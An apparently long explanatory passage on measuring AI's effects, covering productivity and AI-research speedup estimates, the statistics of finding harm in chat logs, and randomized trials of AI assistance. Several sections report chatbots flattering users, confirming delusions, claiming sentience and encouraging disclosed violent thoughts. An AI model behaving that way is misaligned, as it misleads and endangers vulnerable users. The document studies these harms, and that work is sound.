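These limits assume that the user knew roughly how long the task would take. If a task worth 20 minutes unexpectedly took 40, the user lost 20 minutes. The upper limit also assumes that the user could have done the task alone. For someone who can't program, a working stock-tracking tool might be worth a week of their time, even if a programmer could build it in 90 minutes. In notes on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) writes that substitution inflates measures of speed, but that those measures miss the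 higher-value tasks that AI makes possible. METR considers value closer than speed to what it wants to measure, but harder for people to judge.

Task substitution seems to be common. In its study of staff transcripts, METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. METR also looked at eight pull requests by a staff member who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight without AI.

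METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Redoing the statistics might be valuable if it finds an error, but few people would spend days on it by hand.

If q is the substituted share of the unaided time and every task has the same speedup S, then the value produced per minute, compared with working unaided, is between:

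(1 − q) × S + q and S

With a speedup of 5, a q of 27% gives a range of 3.9 to 5, and a q of 47% gives 3.1 to 5. Most of the gain therefore remains after correcting for substitution at these rates. The correction is larger for users with higher speedups. At 11.6, the highest speedup in METR's sample, a q of 47% would reduce the lower limit to 6.6. Neither percentage is precise enough to apply widely, though, because eight pull requests from one person are a tiny sample and the 27% may not be a share of unaided time.

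### From tasks to the whole economy

To project growth in US labour productivity (output per hour of work), Anthropic combined its estimated speedups in this way:

productivity gain = Σⱼ wⱼ × Σₖ hⱼₖ × ln(unaided timeₖ / aided timeₖ)

Here wⱼ is occupation j's share of all US wages, and hⱼₖ is the share of that occupation's working time spent on task k. The wages come from government data, and Claude estimated the time shares. Tasks missing from the sample counted as having no speedup. The weights are based on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics which says that an improvement in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of the economy.

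For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI makes that five times as fast, the natural log of the speedup is 1.61, and the programmers' gain from this task is 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.37. If programmers earned 1% of all wages, the task would add about 0.37 percentage points to national productivity. The gains across all tasks and occupations added up to about 18 points. Anthropic assumed these gains would arrive over ten years as everyone adopted AI, which gives 1.8 points a year. Software developers accounted for 19% of the total.

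US labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so the estimate implies that growth would double. Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a prediction, because the estimate assumes AI's abilities stay at their November 2025 level.

The logarithm counts the extra work people take on when a task takes less time, and assumes that the value of this work falls at a particular rate. If a task that took 90 minutes now takes 18, someone can do five in the time they used to spend on one. If they still do only one, they gain 72 minutes. If they do all five and each of the extra four is worth 90 minutes, they gain 360. The formula gives 1.61 × 90 = 145 minutes, which is correct if the value of additional work falls gradually from 90 minutes per task to 18.

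In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with new data and different assumptions:

| Assumption | Claude.ai, points a year | API, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Multiplied by success rates | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks are complements | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tasks are complements, with success rates | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks are substitutes | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Rare tasks included | About 5 | Not reported |

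To account for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's log speedup by Claude's success rate on that task. It justified this in a footnote by imagining that each task has several parts and that workers use AI only for the parts where it works. Such workers would never lose time on a failed attempt.

Users often discover a failure afterwards. Suppose every task has a speedup of 5 and a success rate of 67%. Anthropic's adjustment reduces the log speedup from 1.61 to 1.08. If users redo the failed third by hand, the average task takes 20% + 33% = 53% of its unaided time, and the log speedup is 0.63. Applying the same proportional reduction to the whole calculation would lower 1.8 points to about 0.7, before counting any time spent checking the successes.

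Tasks are complements when doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The original method corresponds to σ = 1. For complements, Anthropic used σ = 0.5, and its formula for an occupation's speedup then simplifies to:

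occupation's speedup = 1 / Σₖ (hₖ / speedupₖ)

This is the length of the old working day divided by the length of the new one, for someone who still does the same mix of tasks. A researcher who splits the day equally between coding and meetings, and codes four times as fast, would have a speedup of 1 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 1.6. With the same estimate of time saved, the original method would give 2, and METR gets 2.5 in a similar example because it values the extra code as highly as the rest.

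Complements also explain why success rates matter less in the fourth row of the table than in the second. If meetings take up most of the new working day, it makes little difference whether coding is five times as fast or three times as fast.

The rise to about 5 points comes entirely from lowering the minimum for including a task from 200 conversations in a million to 15. This shows a problem with how the method decides which tasks count. If every included task had a speedup of 5, an estimate of 1.8 points would mean that these tasks make up about 11% of US paid work, and an estimate of 5 points would mean about 31%.

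The method assumes AI saves no time on a task that appears in fewer than 200 conversations. Once a task reaches 200, the method assumes that every worker in the country who does it gets the speedup Claude estimated from those conversations. These are probably the cases where users expected AI to help most.

A better calculation would weight each speedup by the share of that task for which AI is useful. Logs can't supply this share because they record how often people brought a task to Claude, but not how often people did it at work.

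### Estimating how fast AI research is moving

Inside an AI company, the value of a task is its contribution to building better models. That contribution has no market price, and some of the work that AI speeds up may add almost nothing to it.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then rated the tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

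No work reached full autonomy, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration with AI. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore measures how much work crossed the threshold from collaborating to leading. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them above it.

The 26% also doesn't measure speedup. If Claude instantly did work that used to take 26% of staff time, the company would get 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much done, assuming the same mix of tasks. The figure could also rise without Claude replacing any human work. If people still led 100 tasks and Claude led 35 new ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share would be 26%. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected more generally that such measures ignore how AI changes what work a company does.

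In a July 2026 note, Kwa started from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research that implied per person. (The note is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.) In the simplest version:

researcher uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

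If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

One might expect the answer to depend heavily on whether coding and other research work are complements. Kwa found that it barely does:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

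If other work is a bottleneck, researchers will spend less time coding, so coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If more code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel at eight times the code, partly by mathematical coincidence.

The result is much more sensitive to the assumed share of time spent coding. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

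AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which Kwa estimates would reduce the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the range falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Code that is barely useful would reduce it further. People at METR mostly get less than a 25-fold speedup on such code, so Kwa argues that an hour's worth of it must have at least 4% of the value of an hour's worth of ordinary code, or they wouldn't write it. The lower limit of 18 minutes for the 90-minute task rests on the same reasoning, which fails if people write code because they enjoy it. A reader of Kwa's note reported that they could test product ideas faster but found good ones only about as often as before.

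Kwa's central estimate is still about 2.5, but this is the uplift in output per researcher, and AI progress also depends on computing power. Using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that doubling would take an uplift of about 5. It also quotes Anthropic's claim that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observed. Redwood Research interprets this as an uplift of about 40 and strongly doubts the claim. If the formula relating uplift to progress has the same mathematical form in each case, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress about 1.6 times as fast on Redwood Research's guess and only 1.2 times as fast on Anthropic's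 claim.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic avoided some of these steps by measuring how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR estimated about 2 overall, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

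This approach doesn't require a price for each task. A Cadillac task that contributes nothing to a better model adds nothing to the index. But the approach does require an estimate of how fast the models would have improved without AI's help. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

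That is close to Kwa's 1.77, but the agreement means little because Kwa compares 2026 with 2021–2024, while METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping with research. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes this, but adds that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

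METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it. The estimates still affect safety decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

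## Estimating harm from logs

Researchers have to decide what to count before they can measure how often a chatbot does harm. Log studies count at least four different things, and the rate of one can be high while the rate of another is close to zero.

Imagine a user who believes a neighbour is spying on them. The user asks a chatbot for help breaking into the neighbour's email, a request that breaks the rules. The chatbot replies that the neighbour's new camera proves the spying, which is harmful model behaviour. The user mentions not having slept for four days, a sign of distress. A week later the user attacks the neighbour, which is an actual injury.

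| What a study counts | What the log contains | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break the rules | The request | The purpose, such as a security test that the owner of the account agreed to |
| Harmful model behaviour | The reply | Facts needed to judge it, such as whether the neighbour really is spying |
| Signs of distress | Whatever the user writes about it | Distress that the user hides, and whether a story is fiction |
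| Actual injury | Sometimes a later message about it | The injury, and whether it would have happened without the chatbot |

A grader can usually recognise rule-breaking requests and harmful replies from the log because they are text. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts without needing to find out whether the spam had hurt anyone. Distress is harder to detect because the log contains only what users choose to write about it. Injury mostly happens after the chat, to someone who may never mention it. Attributing an injury to the chatbot also requires estimating what would have happened without it, as does crediting the chatbot with saved time.

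### When nine flags in ten are wrong

Serious harms are rare, so even an accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity will, on average, correctly flag 95 conversations and wrongly flag 999.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
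| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1% of conversations, 11 times the true rate, and 91% of its flags are wrong. If the true rate doubled to 2 in 1,000, the number of flags would rise by only 9%, from 1,094 to 1,188.

Correcting for grader error can't fix this estimate, because the result is too sensitive to small errors in the measured specificity. If researchers measured the specificity as 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be about 2 in 1,000, twice the true rate, and at 98.9% it would be slightly below zero. Distinguishing between these specificities would take tens of thousands of human labels.

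Reviewing the flagged conversations a second time works better. If a second grader is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it will confirm 90 of the 95 real cases and 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 90% of the remaining flags will be right. But both graders may wrongly flag the same horror story. If the second grader repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 300 false alarms would remain and 23% of the remaining flags would be right.

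A second review also can't recover the five harmful conversations that the first grader missed. To estimate how many there are, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations:

harmful conversations = confirmed among the flagged + number unflagged × share harmful in the random sample

Checking unflagged conversations for missed harm takes a lot of reading. If reviewers check 1,000 of them and find no harm, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). That would mean almost 300 missed cases, three times as many as the grader caught. Lowering the upper limit to about 10 cases would require reading 30,000 conversations. Reviewers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from conversations that the grader nearly flagged, then giving each of those less weight in the estimate. Even a small random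 sample is useful, because it would reveal a grader that was missing harm on a large scale.

### Why harm clusters look worse than their conversations

Every grader has to trade missed cases against false alarms. A team looking for abuse will usually accept many false alarms, because a reviewer can dismiss one in a minute, while a missed case may hurt someone. Anthropic made this choice in the system it now calls Anthropic Insights. In the prompt for writing cluster descriptions, Anthropic tells Claude that descriptions that "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred".

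That makes sense for finding harm, but it distorts any estimate of how common harm is. In its August 2026 guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that the descriptions are sometimes based on the worst interpretation of a conversation. Claude also tends to name some problem, however minor, when asked to describe harms. Ordinary help with a legal question can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The cluster's title may exaggerate the harm further, because titles tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster.

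Harm is harder to estimate when a facet prompts the model to describe what went wrong in every conversation, because the model will always report a problem. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such facets. Researchers can allow the answer "nothing notable", and can also use a separate classifier to select the concerning conversations before clustering them.

To estimate how common a harm is, researchers need fixed categories instead of clusters, and each category needs its own validation.

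### Anthropic's disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest published study of this kind, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. They call this harm "disempowerment" and distinguish conversations that could cause it from those where it seems to have happened.

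The researchers defined three kinds of potential harm. In reality distortion, Claude could mislead the user about the facts, which counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments to Claude. In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote, without changing them. They also rated four conditions that might raise the risk, including the user's vulnerability.

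Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations that had little relevance, such as technical work, or in which the user had malicious aims. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total, from "none" to "severe".

| Label | Closest kind of count | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | Harmful model behaviour | 0.076% |
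| Severe vulnerability | Signs of distress | About 0.3% |
| User adopted a false belief | Actual injury, as far as the log reveals it | 0.048% |
| User regretted an action Claude had guided | Actual injury, as far as the log reveals it | 0.018% |

The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% in software development. Software made up about 40% of conversations, so the overall average is a poor estimate for someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about a relationship.

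Sharma and colleagues checked the screening by running both stages on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Haiku dropped about 12% of the conversations that Opus classified as moderate or severe on at least one measure. If Haiku dropped the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion, the corrected rate would be only about 0.086%, up from 0.076%. But the check can't detect cases that both models missed. The rated conversations were also unusual. Haiku kept 22% of them, three times the share it kept in the main sample.

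False alarms could matter more. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven measures, and Opus's ratings matched theirs exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that Opus can tell mild cases from severe ones, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a rare error. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, about 550 of those 1,140 would be false alarms.

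The results contain at least one such error. The researchers wanted to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but Opus also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common of the five types among the flagged conversations. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the mistake and say their method doesn't give precise estimates.

The researchers describe their figures for harm that had already happened as a probable lower bound, because most people who regret following Claude's advice won't return to the same chat to say so. That is probably right, but it assumes that few conversations were mislabeled as showing harm. The researchers tested the labels on only a handful of real examples, and people can write about conspiracies in fiction or as a joke, which could be mislabeled as harm.

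The study also compares how often different mechanisms appear in the flagged conversations. It finds, for instance, that Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with users than by inventing facts. It bases these comparisons on cluster descriptions and sizes, a practice Anthropic's later guidance discourages. The headline rates come from fixed categories, so they don't have this problem.

User ratings would have been a poor way to find these conversations. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when the user regretted acting or had adopted a value judgment from Claude, and these users often said so in the chat.

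In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain all of the increase. Newer models may have behaved worse, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so that people sent less feedback about them and personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

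### Rates per conversation and per user

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how many people show signs of a mental health crisis, so its main figures are per user instead of per conversation.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
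| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the user rates by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and got 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Some people may be in more than one group. These totals don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have had the same symptoms without it, and some may have got useful help from it.

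OpenAI's 0.07% looks almost identical to Anthropic's 0.076%, but the match is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell, and Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude could have misled someone. Comparing rates per user with rates per conversation also requires a conversion:

share of users affected = rate per conversation × conversations per user / affected conversations per affected user

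If people average 10 conversations a week, Anthropic's 0.076% could correspond to very different shares of users:

| Affected conversations per affected user | Share of users affected in a week |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76% |
| 5 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.076% |

In OpenAI's two columns, the message rate for psychosis or mania is one-seventh of the user rate. So if the average user sends 35 messages a week, an affected user sends about five that show possible signs. Both percentages are rounded, so the real number could be anywhere from roughly half that to 50% more.

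Multiplying a weekly rate by 52 can overstate the yearly rate, because it may count the same people more than once. If 0.07% of users show signs each week, the yearly rate could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting unique users over a longer period.

A rate per user also includes more false alarms as conversations add up, because each one is another chance to flag someone by mistake. With a specificity of 99.99% and 10 conversations per user a week, a grader would wrongly flag about 0.1% of healthy users, which is more than OpenAI's entire estimate of 0.07% for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's grader must have a higher specificity than that, or its estimate would be higher. But the announcement gives no error rates, so a large part of the 0.07% could still be false alarms. OpenAI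 says its system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, and their agreement rate was 71% to 77% on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. That rate doesn't validate the prevalence figures, because it doesn't cover judgments about which users were unwell. OpenAI also estimates that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses in these conversations. This measures harmful model behaviour, but without the original rate, nobody outside the company can tell how many undesirable responses remain.

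In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used a simpler way to avoid counting heavy users repeatedly. It sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. It selected those in which people wanted personal guidance and used a classifier to detect sycophancy, meaning that Claude told users what they wanted to hear. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

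At 9%, false alarms are less of a problem than at 0.076%. A grader with 99% specificity would wrongly flag at most 1% of conversations, so most of its flags would be right. But the 9% is a rate of sycophancy, which may do no harm. Telling someone that their plan for a difficult phone call sounds perfect is sycophantic, but the call may still go well. Anthropic also found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. A comparison made with the same grader is easier to support than an exact rate, provided the newer model's sycophancy isn't harder to spot.

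### Starting from people who were harmed

Researchers can also start with reported harm and then examine the logs. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Journalists had independently investigated some of the cases.

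The histories contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Moore and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check them for 28 features and compared its labels with their own on 560 messages. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the researchers. For most features, a message counted as showing the feature if the model scored it at least 7 out of 10. For harm-related features, the researchers raised the threshold to 9, accepting more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms.

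In the chat logs of 19 people, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages, and more than 80% of their messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. These figures can't be used to estimate how often delusional spirals occur, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out histories without signs of delusion. They also don't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well.

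The cases could still help with prevalence studies, because testing a grader's sensitivity requires known injuries. With the participants' consent, Anthropic or OpenAI could run its grader on these histories and see how many of the 19 people it would have flagged, and how early. A grader that reads one conversation at a time might do badly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians describe some users drifting into delusion over days or weeks, and adds that people can lose sleep or withdraw from others even when no message is overtly unsafe. *DelusionEval* (2026) similarly argues that general-use chat datasets don't capture the long conversations of vulnerable people.

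Medical records are better evidence that an injury occurred, but they don't establish what caused it either. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case of mania with psychosis in which the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main one. They say that measuring how common such harms are will require studies that follow whole populations over time. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

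### The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, one based mainly on logs and the other on a randomized trial. Both used the same graders, so comparing them shows what changes when researchers assign how people use a chatbot instead of letting them choose.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. They used five automated graders to detect broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. When one of these detected its theme, more specific graders checked for signs such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers tested the graders on only a small set of internal examples and called the results descriptive.

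The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they added its 1,000 heaviest users to a group of "power users", and they compared this group with randomly chosen voice users. Power users' conversations showed every kind of emotional sign more often. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed any given sign rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group.

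The researchers also surveyed 4,076 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations, which suggests that the graders measured something real, although this comparison included only about 400 people. Over three months, emotional signs stayed level or declined for most power users and increased for a minority. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or other events in those people's lives had caused the increases. The declines are also hard to interpret, because the researchers picked people on a day of unusually heavy use, and their behaviour might have returned to normal anyway.

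*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people.

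Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The table gives the estimated differences from text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
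| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All of these differences are statistically significant but tiny. They also aren't purely the result of random assignment, because the assigned mode changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so among people with equal usage, the text users were somewhat keener than the voice users. Dependence and problematic use were first measured after the first week, so the estimates for them leave out any effect that had appeared by then.

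With usage time held equal, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03 points), but less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06). Heavier users in every group were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent. The researchers didn't assign usage time beyond the five-minute minimum, so this result is a correlation, as it would be in a log study. Heavier use may make people lonelier, result from loneliness, or both.

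Participants were slightly less lonely on average after the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations.

The two studies disagree most clearly about voice. In a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text. But when the mode was assigned at random, Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Someone with only the logs could wrongly conclude that voice makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

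The trial could also measure loneliness and time with other people, which the logs don't contain. But it was much less informative about the heaviest users, because the average participant spent only about five minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest averaged 28. The logs cover people who chose to talk to ChatGPT far more than a study required, including the few whose conversations were mostly emotional.

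A trial of 981 people is also too small to study rare harms. If 1 in 1,000 people were seriously harmed, the researchers would expect about one case, with a 37% chance of seeing none. OpenAI's logs would include thousands of such people, but the company would usually know only what they had typed.

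## What randomized trials find and why the numbers differ

Rare harms need enormous trials, but time savings don't, because everyone who takes part spends time on their tasks and so adds to the result. Suppose 200 café owners each have a supply contract to read, and a coin flip decides which of them may use a chatbot. Nobody learns how long any one owner would have taken otherwise. But the coin flip has nothing to do with the length of the contract or the skill of the owner, so the two groups should be alike on average. The difference between their average times then estimates the effect of allowing the chatbot:

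average effect = average time with the chatbot allowed − average time without it

The researchers can also time what the owners do outside the chat and count the owners who gave up or never opened the chatbot. Logs lack a comparison group and most of these outcomes.

Some trials randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, while others randomly assign workers. When tasks are assigned, each person does some with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel and a few participants can be enough. But people allowed to use AI for only half their tasks are unlikely to reorganise their working day around it. Assigning workers makes such changes possible but requires many more participants.

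Even then, a worker whose colleagues don't have the tool can't change every part of the job. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that office workers with an AI tool mainly changed what they could change alone, not what needed coordination. Assigning the tool to whole teams could reveal coordinated changes. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a trial at Procter & Gamble that covered both individuals and teams. The trial involved 776 professionals, according to the researchers' summary, *Having an AI on your team can increase performance*.

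### Trials with set tasks

Several recent trials gave people tasks they would have struggled to do alone. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI access to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Some tasks came from the apprentices' curriculum, and others deliberately went beyond it. On the tasks beyond the curriculum, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Immediately afterwards, the apprentices with AI understood the tasks no worse than those without it.

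Estimates from logs would miss this kind of benefit because they are based on how long a skilled person would take without AI, and an apprentice might never have finished the task alone.

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a similar trial with 573 participants. Consultants were trained to use ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their skills, while a control group worked without this help. The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, but not as high as data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the control group, so the gain seems to have depended on keeping the tool.

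How much AI helps also depends on education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, with or without an AI assistant. AI helped people at every level of education, but helped those with less education substantially more. A trial inside one company could miss this difference, because companies tend to hire people with similar qualifications for the same job.

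AI can save time but make the work worse. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) reports a trial with 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at all three kinds of task tested. It improved the quality of their work when they had to package existing knowledge or create something new, but lowered it when they had to acquire knowledge. Reading a contract to find out what it says is probably closest to acquiring knowledge, so AI could save the café owner time and leave them worse informed.

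The researchers chose the tasks in all four trials, so the results show how AI affects people given such tasks, but not how often the tasks come up at work or whether people would use AI for them.

### Customer service at Alibaba

A randomized field trial randomly assigns AI access to people doing their real work. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, with 5,940 customer-service agents on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. All had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a random 2,895 of them had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen models of the time, which are now very old. Agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

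Agents with access to the assistant used a suggestion in only about 22% of their chats, and 18% of these agents never used one. So the effect of having access is much smaller than the effect of using the assistant, and the researchers estimated both.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
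| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

The second column comes from this formula:

effect of use = effect of access / increase in use caused by access

For the ratings, 0.042 / 0.184 implies that access raised use by about 23 percentage points. The formula holds only if access makes no difference to agents who ignore the suggestions. Ni and colleagues checked this on agents who never used the assistant and found that access had no significant effect on the main outcomes. The estimate applies only to agents who used the assistant more because they had access, and those who ignored it might have benefited less.

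Agents who used the assistant more tended to have lower ratings and longer chats before the trial, so comparing heavy users with light users would have made the assistant look worse than it was.

The gains are small in absolute terms, since the average chat lasted just under eight minutes and 1.1% of that is about five seconds. Customers gave higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often, after roughly 38% of chats. A grader that read only the chats might have taken the happier customers as a sign that agents were solving more problems.

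The average also doesn't show that results worsened for the fifth of agents who had the best ratings before the trial. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back. These agents spent longer away from each chat while handling others, and the researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted their routine.

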